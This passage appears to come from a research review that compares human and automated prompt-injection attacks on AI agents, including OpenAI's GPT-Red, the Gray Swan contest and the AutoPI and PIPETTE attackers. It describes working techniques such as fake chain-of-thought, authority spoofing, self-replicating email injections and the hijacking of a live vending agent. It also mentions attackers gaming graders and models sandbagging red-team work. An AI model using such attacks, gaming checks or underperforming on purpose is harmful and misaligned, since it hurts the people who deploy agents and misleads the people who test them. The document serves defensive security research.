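Mulla and colleagues had to infer which attacks were automated, because users weren't asked whether they had written a program. They grouped each user's attempts on a challenge into sessions, with a new session starting after any gap of more than five minutes. In the clearest cases, they labeled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. They then used a statistical classifier to pick out suspicious sessions from the rest, based on features such as how regular the timing was, and two language models to read those sessions and classify them as automated or manual.

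GPT-4o labeled 881 sessions as automated and Claude 3.7 labeled 580, so the two judges disagreed on at least 301. The team says it counted a session as automated if either judge did, which should give at least 881, but it reports 868. It also acknowledges that the method probably labels some manual sessions as automated.

The rules also tie automation to persistence. Someone who sends three messages and leaves is counted as a manual failure, while a session of more than 1,000 requests is counted as automated even if a person typed them all. If every attempt had the same 1.97 percent chance of success, a session of eight attempts would succeed 15 percent of the time and a session of 72 would succeed 76 percent of the time. Real attempts are not identical or independent, but the number of attempts could still explain much of the advantage of automated sessions. This matters to anyone who wants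 to know whether programs choose better attacks than people, though it may not matter to an attacker who automates in order to make many attempts easily.

Skill is another possible explanation. Users who can write an attack program probably know more about AI systems than the average visitor, and 41 percent of all users never solved a challenge. The paper doesn't compare the same users with and without automation, so it can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of skill.

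Mulla and colleagues discuss a different kind of selection, in which automation is more common on hard challenges because people have little reason to automate one they can solve by hand in five minutes. This seems to have made little difference to the overall gap in success rates. The published rates imply that manual users would still have succeeded about 48 percent of the time if they had attempted the challenges in the same proportions as automated users.

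The paper recommends using human creativity to find a promising idea and automation to explore it, but its figures only weakly support this. Users who mixed manual and automated sessions on a challenge solved it 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 76.9 percent for those who used only automation. Some of the mixed group had probably turned to automation after failing to solve the challenge by hand, so the lower figure doesn't show that mixing is a bad idea.

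### Where people did better

Automated users had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. On one called turtle, where a language model can run commands on a computer, 75 percent of them succeeded, compared with 8 percent of manual users. But only about four people automated it. The five challenges that favoured manual work have the same weakness:

| Challenge | Task | Manual | Automated | Automated users, roughly |
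|---|---|---|---|---|
| librarian | Reach protected data in a database | 41% | 25% | 4 |
| squeeze3 | Extract a secret despite a limit on output | 9% | 0% | 2 |
| squeeze2 | Extract a secret despite a limit on output | 57% | 50% | 6 |
| extractor | Extract protected knowledge | 33% | 27% | 15 |
| whatistheflag3 | Extract a secret from the model's instructions | 51% | 50% | 13 |

Mulla and colleagues conclude that people do relatively well when a challenge calls for creative reasoning. These numbers are small, and two of their examples illustrate the idea better. One user got a model to reveal its secret on the 12th try by asking for it as part of a guessing game. An automated session on a database challenge failed 613 times, then got the data by misspelling the protected table's name and claiming the request was safe. A person would probably have given up on that approach much sooner.

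Successful manual attacks were also quicker, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones. The selection of easy challenges affects this comparison most, since people who solve a challenge in two minutes never write a program for it.

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) had language models work on 70 Crucible challenges without a human operator, usually with ten tries at each. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43. No model solved extractor2, which 102 people in the Crucible data had solved, or two of the hardest challenges, brig1 and brig2, which 14 and 10 people had solved. But three models solved turtle, each in one of its ten tries. People and programs therefore failed at different challenges, though models from early 2025 are long out of date and their failures are weak evidence about current models.

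*AIRTBench* also claims that models were over 5,000 times faster than people on hard challenges. The human average for brig1 was 2,440 hours, or more than 100 days. Mulla and colleagues count all the time between a user's first attempt and the solution, including nights and holidays, and the *AIRTBench* figure makes sense only if it was measured in a similar way. The models' times count only the minutes they spent on the task. The models were certainly faster, but a fair ratio would compare their times with the hours people actually worked.

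### New attacks and recorded ones

Neither study tested a model fitted to logs of earlier attacks. The contestants and the Crucible users wrote new attacks and adjusted them in response to the target's answers, much as the programs did. Their results are evidence about skilled people with time to experiment. A model fitted to logs could do much worse, or resemble ordinary attackers more closely.

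AgentDojo's static attack is the closest these experiments come to replaying a recorded attack, and it did badly. But it is a single fixed template written by researchers. An attacker that used records to produce new variations on known strategies might have done much better. Nasr and colleagues looked through the search's attempts and found encodings, foreign languages, fake system messages and similar disguises, but at a glance no strategy that was completely new to the research literature or the internet. A list of known strategies might therefore have covered most of what worked.

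The value of a recorded attack also depends on which model it was aimed at. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports on a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. They hijacked each of the 13 models at least once. When the organizers later tried the successful attacks on other models, attacks that had worked on more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. A tester who replays attacks collected from easy targets against a well-defended model will therefore tend to underestimate what the same people could do to it.

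## OpenAI's self-trained attacker compared with human red teamers

In July 2026, OpenAI published a comparison of its attacker, GPT-Red, with human attacks from the contest that CAISI reported on. GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, mainly by prompt injection, and keeps for internal use. On a replica of the contest, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while people succeeded in 13 percent. GPT-Red may well be the stronger attacker on this task, but the two percentages probably don't measure the same thing.

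### Training the attacker and its targets together

The Go attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, whereas GPT-Red's targets could learn while it was attacking them. The *GPT-Red* paper describes each round of training roughly as follows:

1. The software picks a task, such as answering a question from a user's files, and one of several defender models to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could have planted text, such as a web page or an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to delete a folder or send out a secret key.
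3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks look for attacks that break the rules, which earn nothing.
5. The defender works on the task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

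Without the requirement to finish the task, a defender could win by refusing to do anything.

The rules for GPT-Red are meant to match what a real outsider could do. It may change one result that a tool, such as a search engine, returns to the agent, or a few unimportant files, but it can't edit the user's instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is about to replace, and it gets a limited number of tries. OpenAI made most of the scenarios by converting tasks it already used to train its models, including web research, email, programming and reading screenshots. Because the rules specify only what an attacker can reach, the training doesn't depend on an estimate of how often real attackers would try each attack.

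GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

Some of the attackers' successes came from exploiting the automatic grader. In one example, the defender was told not to use certain symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grader counted as a violation. The paper calls ambiguous cases like this a common trick of its attackers. It reports additional filters for jailbreaks, including one that rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation. This filter ties the attacks only weakly to human behaviour, since a plausible message may still be one that no real attacker would send.

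### A contest with 41 scenarios

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which Gray Swan held over three weeks in late 2025. It offered $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from nine companies. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that use tools for jobs such as shopping or finance, 15 programming agents, and eight agents that operate a computer through its screen.

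In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The contestant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox, trying to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, a language model also judged the agent's visible reply, and the requirements always included that the reply not reveal the attack.

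Contestants could read the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger, but the models' names were hidden. They could try an attack and ask for a verdict only if the result looked promising. Dziemian and colleagues consider this easier than a real attack, because a criminal would first have to find out what the agent was doing and which tools it had.

The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2 percent of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that people were running out of working attacks when the contest ended.

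The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity. One person wrote all 63 versions of an attack that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. Those versions worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The results therefore describe a few skilled and persistent people much better than they describe an average participant.

### What the 84 and 13 percent count

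OpenAI's *GPT-Red* announcement presents both figures as shares of scenarios, but the paper describes the same comparison using average attack success rates. OpenAI's researchers took the contest's environments, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1.

The 13 percent is unlikely to be the share of scenarios that people broke. Dziemian and colleagues' collection of successful attacks includes at most nine for any one model and scenario. It contains 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, so people must have broken that model in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32 percent. The 13 percent can't be the contest's success rate per attempt either, because no model's rate was above 8.5 percent.

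A more likely explanation is that OpenAI replayed recorded human attacks and averaged the results. Contestants had written many of those attacks for other models, and even a successful attack doesn't always work twice. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the success rate was 50 percent or somewhat higher. If this explanation is right, the 13 percent mostly measures how well recorded attacks transfer to GPT-5.1, and people who could keep attacking it would have done better.

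GPT-Red could also test many versions of an attack on the defender, and only the final version counted. In an example from a different set of tasks, it wrote a short program that tested five versions five times each in a single step. The contest's figures leave out exact repeats, so those 25 tests would have counted as five attempts. At the contest's average success rate of 3.2 percent, 50 independent attempts would include at least one success 80 percent of the time, though GPT-5.1 was probably harder to break than the average model.

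GPT-Red's advantage over human red teamers comes partly from its training, not just from retries. The paper also reports results for GPT-5.5 without that training. When GPT-5.5 had to write an attack without testing it, its average success rate was about the same as the humans'. Access to the defender raised the rate considerably, but GPT-Red did better still with the same number of calls to the defender.

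GPT-Red and the human contestants also got different feedback. After an attempt, GPT-Red's testing tool can return a record of everything the defender did, comments from judge models and the probabilities of the defender's words. Those probabilities can show that a failed attack nearly worked, which a contestant who saw only the agent's response couldn't know. Feedback seems to matter a lot. In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, revising one attack step by step worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

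Contestants also had less reason than GPT-Red to concentrate on GPT-5.1. They could choose among 13 models and any of the open scenarios, and GPT-5.1 was added only for the second main round. GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in each scenario, after training against other OpenAI models.

OpenAI ran the attacker, the target and the scoring on its own copy of the contest, and small differences in the set-up could change the result. For example, contestants faced GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off, so attacks written for that version might fail more often if the copy had reasoning on. Contestants also had to hide their attacks. Only about a quarter to half of the attacks that triggered the harmful action, depending on the model, also passed the second judge, which checked for concealment. A copy that ignored concealment would therefore produce much higher success rates than the contest did.

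### Why people had come out ahead in 2025

Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with a search program on 29 scenarios. Together, the contestants broke every scenario, while also competing for a $200 prize for the shortest working prompt on each challenge. The search program broke 69 percent of the scenarios.

Much of the reversal probably comes from how each study counted human success. The 2025 study counted a scenario as broken if any of several hundred people succeeded. OpenAI's human figure seems to be an average over many attacks, so failed attempts lower it, while GPT-Red could discard its failures before submitting. Under the 2025 rule, people would have scored at least 32 percent against GPT-5.1 if the replica used all 41 scenarios, and 100 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main rounds.

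The programs have also improved. An untrained GPT-5.5 with access to the defender already beat the human average, and nothing like GPT-Red's training existed in 2025. OpenAI had trained an earlier attacker by reinforcement learning, but only against a browser agent. To find out how much of the reversal is real progress, researchers would have to give GPT-Red and a group of people the same model, scenarios and number of tries, and report the average and best results for each side. The *GPT-Red* paper cautions that its result doesn't mean the program is better than people in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

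### Attacks credited to GPT-Red

OpenAI presents the "fake chain-of-thought" attack as a new class that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. Many models write out private reasoning before they answer, and this attack plants text that imitates it. The model then continues as if it had already decided to do what the attacker wants. The *GPT-Red* announcement reports that such attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

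But people were using the same idea by late 2025. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to help sort the contest attempts into 27 strategies. "Fake Chain of Thought" had the highest success rate, 4.3 percent over 13,878 attempts. It also ranked among the three best strategies against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open-weight models. OpenAI's paper says the discovery was independent and that another research group made it at about the same time.

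GPT-Red's contribution was probably to make the attack reliable. The difference between 4.3 and 95 percent exaggerates the improvement, because the contest's 4.3 percent includes every clumsy attempt on all 13 models, while the 95 percent comes from a program that had specialized in this one technique. The tasks also differed. But the attack appeared late in training, after simpler ones had stopped working, as one would expect if the program was refining it against defenders that kept improving. A red team that knew about the technique from the contest records could still have badly underestimated it.

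OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a working system, a vending machine business in its office that an AI agent runs. The agent, which the company Andon Labs built, talks to customers on the messaging service Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red got a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals:

- It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.
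- It had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents.
- It cancelled another customer's order.

The price attack used false information to make the message seem to come from a trusted administrator. Contestants had used some form of pretending to be someone in authority in more than 111,000 attempts. The test is good evidence that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live agent. It doesn't show that GPT-Red was better at this than a person, since no human red team attacked the same machine, and most outsiders wouldn't have had such a close simulation.

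In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed prompt injections that copy themselves, like a computer worm. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes an email with hidden instructions that make an agent quote the whole message in its reply, which sends the instructions on to the recipient. In another example, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. OpenAI saw these attacks only in simulations, and its published examples show one agent reproducing the text, not a chain of agents infecting each other.

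CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its researchers added self-replication to the usual goals. It also reports that a smaller model trained in the style of GPT-Red found the email and file attacks, while GPT-5.5 found a more complicated attack that led an agent through several Slack messages.

A tester who followed human research on prompt injection would already have had the general idea behind the new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite research from 2024 on injections that spread between agents. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that the security company Radware had found a flaw in ChatGPT that allowed worm-like spreading, and that OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16, 2025. The new attacks added working examples against newer models and a way to produce more of them for training.

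### Testing a model that trained on the attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then tested that model in several ways. The two *GPT-Red* publications report these results:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Recorded human attacks from the contest | None |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Under 4% |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| Attacks and types of task kept out of training | From 11% to just under 50% |

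In a direct injection, a user tries to override the instructions of the company running the system. The automatic grader recorded one success among the human attacks, but a person checked it and found that the grader was wrong.

A developer who relied on the recorded human attacks would therefore have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.6 was perfectly safe against prompt injection, as the last row of the table shows. But some of those tests used only the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, so the rates don't predict how often an ordinary attack will work.

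The low rates against GPT-Red itself are encouraging but hard to interpret, because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same program. KataGo also learned to resist the attackers it trained on, but newly trained attackers still beat it. A harder test would be to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 and measure how much computing it needs to find a successful attack. OpenAI intends to keep training stronger attackers, and it says that further training has already found new threats to existing models.

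### Where a trained attacker is narrow

In early experiments, OpenAI's researchers trained the attacker together with a single defender. The attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, the same mode collapse seen in earlier trained attackers. The researchers also tried training the attacker against a defender that stayed fixed. The attacker got better at breaking that defender but did worse against others. An attacker trained this way could give a system's owner a useful list of faults but still be a poor guide to faults in the next version.

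The researchers used many defenders, each good at resisting different attacks, so that no single trick would work on all of them. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that broke one model often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weakness. The researchers also say that GPT-Red's attacks are varied, but they base this mainly on their impressions from reading them.

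GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks. More fundamentally, someone else chooses the scenario, the goal and where to place the attack, so GPT-Red can't notice that a company has forgotten to protect some other entry point, just as the simulated network attackers couldn't use a route missing from their map. SecurityWeek reported in November 2026 that a model asked to red-team may also not try its hardest. OpenAI has kept human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red, as well as other safeguards and live monitoring.

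### How developers combine contests and trained attackers

Other developers also use both human contests and automated attackers. Anthropic proposed and helped design the 2025 contest. Gray Swan gave each participating company, including Anthropic, the attacks on its own models, and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes. Dziemian and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 as an example of the use of Shade, Gray Swan's trained attacker, which looks for new attacks.

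The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI among the contest's partners. The report comes from Reflection, another AI developer, and covers both Shade and the contest in describing how Reflection tested its model Beam. Gray Swan has turned the contest into a series, with a round in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. It has also started a three-week bug bounty, in which people earn money for hijacking agents set up the way companies deploy them. Reflection is one of the sponsors.

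Developers can use the recorded attacks for training as well as testing. *GPT-Red* describes rewarding a model for resisting attacks by human red teamers, other language models or real attackers as common practice. It objects that such collections are small, so a model can learn to resist those particular attacks and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. A program like GPT-Red can supply far more examples, but they may become less like the attacks people make.

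Repeated contests can show whether that is happening. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios and current models for each round because a fixed collection of attacks soon goes out of date. If a model has trained on a program's attacks and people can still break it easily in the next round, the program has missed something. But contestants are a limited substitute for criminals. They work for prizes on scenarios someone else chose, and they don't have to find a victim or profit from the attack.

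## How many different techniques trained attackers find

In 2026, several research teams began counting how many different techniques a trained attacker succeeds with. Their measure, technique coverage, is the share of known attack techniques that an attacker uses successfully at least once.

### When success and coverage disagree

Suppose a tester has ten scenarios, and four techniques can hijack the model in some of them:

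| Technique | Scenarios it breaks |
|---|---|
| Authority claim | 1 to 9 |
| Fake tool result | 1 to 5 |
| Fictional setting | 4 to 6 |
| Foreign language | 10 |

One attacker always claims authority and breaks nine of the ten scenarios with that one technique. Another divides its attempts among all four techniques and breaks only six scenarios, but its attacks cover every technique. The developer then trains the model until it resists every technique in the recorded attacks. If those attacks came from the authority attacker, the other three techniques still break seven scenarios (1 to 6 and 10), but if they came from the more varied attacker, none of the four techniques works any more. The authority attacker's 90 percent success rate is still the better estimate of how vulnerable the original model was, so an owner might well want both attackers.

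A search can also miss many of the successful attacks that a single technique makes possible. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which Google DeepMind gave an adaptive attacker 150 attempts per scenario against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The attacker succeeded in 40 percent of scenarios when it could choose its own approach, and in 64 percent when it could only insert fake turns of conversation.

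In *ASPIRE*, a Google team (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) measured the disagreement using its own attacker, in which two language-model "experts" propose tests. The explore expert looks for new kinds of failure, and the exploit expert repeats and extends attacks that look promising. Each test combines a harmful consequence, an injection method and a place to plant the injected text, and each combination that succeeds at least once counts as a distinct vulnerability.

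| Experts used | Tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploit expert had the higher success rate but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. The test design caused part of that gap, because the expert on its own could only work on candidates identified before testing began. The totals also count vulnerabilities rather than techniques, so the same trick in an email and in a calendar entry counts twice.

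Defences can rank differently by how much they lower the attack success rate and by how many distinct vulnerabilities they remove. PIGuard lowered *ASPIRE*'s success rate the most, from 52.4 to 42.0 percent, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0 percent. But Damianakis and Psounis report that MELON removed 18.8 percent of the distinct vulnerabilities, while PIGuard removed 12.5 percent. Neither defence reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

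### How a reward for success narrows an attacker

RL-Hammer (2025) and PISmith (2026) are language models that learned to write prompt injections through reinforcement learning. Both use a group-relative update. The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same task, and each gets a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. As Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) explain in *PISmith*, training then calculates an advantage for each attack,

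A = (r − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Attacks with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely.

Take a group of 16 attacks, five of which succeed. Each success has an advantage of 1.48 and each failure −0.67. If the attacker's only decision is which technique to use, the push each technique gets is the sum of the advantages of its attempts:

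| Technique | Attempts | Successes | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority claim | 10 | 4 | +1.89 |
| Fake tool result | 1 | 1 | +1.48 |
| Fictional setting | 5 | 0 | −3.37 |

Training reinforces the authority claim most because the attacker already uses it often, even though it worked 40 percent of the time and the fake tool result worked on its only try. A technique that the attacker uses 1 percent of the time is missing from 85 percent of groups this size, so it gets no credit in those groups.

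If the authority claim eventually works every time, all 16 rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Training then doesn't encourage any other technique, even one that would work just as well. This is called mode collapse, and it can happen even when the reward has no flaw. OpenAI's GPT-Red narrowed its range of techniques in a similar way when it trained against a single defender.

Strong defences can cause an earlier collapse. Yin and colleagues found that when almost every attempt fails, the attacker copies the few that happened to succeed, its attacks become more alike, and it stops exploring before it finds anything broadly effective. PISmith counters this with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the attacker spreads its probability over possible next words. It also gives successes more weight in training while they are rare.

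The entropy bonus shrinks as the average reward rises towards a threshold. This makes sense for an attacker that only needs to get past a defence, but He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that the pressure to explore fades once the attacker finds one strategy that works.

RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding the attacker for producing attacks that differed from each other. They compared attacks by their overlap in short runs of words, or by the distance between numerical representations of the texts. The attacker kept using the same strategy and earned the reward by changing letter case and phrasing or by adding irrelevant text at the start.

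Measures that compare wording don't reliably show how many techniques an attacker has found, because wording and strategy can vary separately. One message may claim to come from a finance director and ask for a payment, while another claims to come from an IT administrator and asks for a file. The two may share hardly any words, yet both rely on claimed authority. Names, email addresses and account numbers also make up much of an injection, so they dominate the comparison. PISmith's entropy bonus has the same weakness, because an attacker can choose its words more randomly without changing its approach.

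### A list of 34 techniques

Counting techniques requires a rule for when two attacks use the same one. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) proposes PIAtlas, a taxonomy that classifies a prompt injection by how its text tries to make the model comply. The taxonomy ignores the attacker's goal, where the attacker plants the text, and the method that produced the text.

The six classes of attack come from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction, in which it reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs the reasons to comply, judges the situation and chooses a form of reply. An attacker can interfere with each step. The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques, and one attack can belong to several classes.

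Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 4,663 attack templates from 13 public benchmarks to see which classes attackers use. The model also labeled 4,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people tried to get past the working defenses of a simulated email assistant.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Benchmark templates | Contest attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
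| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 7 | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The text's apparent source | 5 | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | 8 | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The role or situation | 4 | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | 3 | 8% | 12% |

Most contestants relied on obfuscation, but replaying the benchmark templates would hardly test it. Individual benchmarks cover even fewer techniques. AgentDojo's 36 templates include no scenario framing or output coercion, and many of the low attack success rates that developers have published for their defences come from tests with those templates.

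Some of the contrast comes from one benchmark, ASB, which supplies 2,000 of the templates and contains almost nothing outside the first two classes. Without it, social engineering would appear in about half of the benchmark templates, not far below the contest's 67 percent. The other large gaps would remain: obfuscation would appear in about 9 percent of the templates and structural spoofing in about a third.

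The contest column mostly reflects failed attacks, because only about 2 percent of the distinct submissions achieved their goal. Contestants also faced filters, which gave them a reason to disguise their text that attackers of an unfiltered system would not have. The results come from a single contest, and Damianakis and Psounis say that others should repeat the comparison. Still, the comparison gives little reason to treat a benchmark of researchers' templates as a record of what people do when they face a defence.

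### Working through the list

In November 2026, Damianakis and Psounis published AutoPI, an attacker that uses PIAtlas as a checklist. In each scenario, it does the following:

1. It tries the attack template that comes with the benchmark.
2. For each sub-technique, a language model writes a one-line attack that fits the scenario. AutoPI adds one sub-technique to the published list, which makes 132.
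3. For each line that fails, the model writes up to three variants of the same sub-technique, using a judge model's comments on what went wrong.

AutoPI makes at most 529 attempts, stops at the first success, and needs no training. In another mode, it skips the list and uses its attempts to rewrite the benchmark's template.

Damianakis and Psounis compared both modes with other recent attackers on 949 AgentDojo scenarios. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, a model with downloadable weights. One of the other attackers, CtH from *Climbing the Hill* (2026), was trained by reinforcement learning against three increasingly robust OpenAI models. Another, PIMiner, uses a library of strategies it collected by attacking the same target model on AgentDojo.

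| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques, of 34 | Sub-techniques, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the template | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| AutoPI, sweeping the list | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| Benchmark's template, unchanged | 10.4% | 5 | 5 |

CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as the sweep with ten fewer techniques, but the success rates and technique counts come from different compute budgets. For the success rates, each attacker was limited to the amount of compute the sweep used. The technique counts for CtH and PIMiner come from longer runs, in which CtH broke 87.4 percent of scenarios, and the extra attempts could only have helped their coverage.

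CtH was less varied than its 21 techniques suggest, because coverage counts a technique once whether it appears in one success or in hundreds. Over 99 percent of CtH's successes contained an authority claim, and 95 percent included an argument that the model had some obligation to comply. In the sweep, no technique appeared in more than 72 percent of successes. The sweep's attacks were also shorter, with a median of 31 words compared with 219 for CtH, so each had less room to combine techniques.

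AutoPI's two modes give the cleanest comparison, since neither involves training and both use the same language model to write attacks. With 529 attempts each, rewriting the template broke 67.0 percent of scenarios with 20 techniques, and the sweep broke 42.9 percent with 31. Almost all rewritten attacks kept at least one technique from the template, so a search that starts from a good attack tends to stay near it.

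The three techniques that never worked for the sweep each worked for one of the other attackers. All 34 techniques could therefore hijack Qwen3.6-35B in at least one scenario, and a developer who fixed only the model's weakness to the authority claim would have left it vulnerable to many others.

### How much of the lead comes from the measure

Technique counts grow with the number of successes, because each success is another chance to include a rare technique. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also compared random samples of 98 successes from each attacker. The sweep averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. With equal sample sizes, the sweep's lead over PIMiner falls from nine techniques to 2.5.

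The order changes in smaller samples. On IPI Arena, the released version of the 41 contest scenarios that OpenAI used for GPT-Red, samples of eight successes contained 16.9 techniques for PIMiner, 13.5 for CtH and 8.8 for the sweep. A typical PIMiner attack combines about five techniques, while a typical sweep attack uses fewer than two, so a few PIMiner attacks cover more of the list than the same number of sweep attacks. On AgentDojo, the sweep leads only in samples of about 60 or more successes.

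A more basic concern is that AutoPI writes its attacks from PIAtlas, the same list of techniques used to measure their variety, and the same two researchers created both. The researchers did have a language model label each attack from its text alone, with no information about which attacker wrote it or which technique was intended. Only 73 percent of the sweep's successes showed the intended sub-technique, so AutoPI did not get credit just for attempting one. But variety outside the list still isn't counted, and only AutoPI had the list to work from.

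Damianakis and Psounis checked for this by measuring variety without the taxonomy. They used two language models to turn each attack into a vector, or list of numbers, and averaged the distances between pairs. In samples of 98 attacks, the average distance with one model was 0.47 for the sweep, 0.45 for PIMiner and 0.32 for CtH. With the other model, it was 0.53 for PIMiner and between 0.48 and 0.50 for both the sweep and CtH.

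The model that favoured AutoPI is the less independent of the two. The researchers had instructed it to represent how an attack persuades, and had recommended that set-up in *SoK* because it reproduced the PIAtlas categories best. But the sweep led with both models on scenarios that the benchmark's own template could not break. AutoPI clearly covers more of its own list, but there is only mixed evidence that its attacks are more varied in a wider sense.

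There is hardly any evidence about well-defended models. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust target in the study, the sweep broke six of 97 scenarios, CtH and PIMiner broke five each, and the unchanged template broke four. The paper's abstract describes AutoPI's success rate as 20 to 50 percent higher than the other attackers', which means six scenarios compared with five, or with four for an attacker that ran on fewer scenarios. The sweep's successes covered nine techniques and CtH's covered seven, a gap that one more success for CtH could have closed.

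### Training a model on the attacks

Also in November 2026, He, Wang and colleagues tested whether a model trained on a narrow set of attacks does worse against new ones. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against two small models on 560 tasks and collected every attack that worked. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith hijacked the model in 69 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33 percent and produced 4,282.

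They then trained each model to resist one of the collections, either by rewarding it for finishing the user's task safely or by having it copy examples of correct behaviour. For the test, they used 40 tasks from AgentDojo and three kinds of attack that the models had not met in training. Two of the three adapt to the target, including the genetic search from the study by Nasr and colleagues. The table gives the hijack rate for whichever attack did best, and its last column covers PIPETTE, the team's own attacker:

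| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, by reward | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, by example | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, by reward | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, by example | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the less robust model in three of the four cases. Out of 40 tasks, the number hijacked was 11 for RL-Hammer and 19 for PISmith in the first case, 6 and 5 in the second, 10 and 11 in the third, and 6 and 8 in the fourth. Only the first gap is large, and two equally robust models would differ by eight or more tasks about one time in twelve. The experiment shows that a larger collection of successful attacks doesn't guarantee a safer model, but it is much weaker evidence that a larger collection does harm.

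The 40 tasks were also unusual, because He, Wang and colleagues chose ones in which simple fixed attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B. The hijack rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary tasks. A hijack rate may also be low because the model does less for its user, which gives an attacker less to hijack. Llama-8B completed 40 percent of its normal tasks before training by example on RL-Hammer's attacks and 15 percent afterward.

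### Paying for new techniques

PIPETTE is meant to avoid mode collapse by rewarding new strategies. It keeps a dictionary of the strategies it has used so far:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details of the task.
2. A statistical method condenses these descriptions into 32 recurring strategies.
3. Another language model rates how fully the most relevant strategies explain a new attack. The result is a score E between 0 and 1.
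4. Every 25 training steps, PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary but keeps the old descriptions, so the attacker gains little by returning to an earlier trick.

The extra reward for an attack is

coverage reward = r · (1 − E).

A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is, which discourages gibberish. A successful attack that the dictionary explains completely also earns nothing extra.

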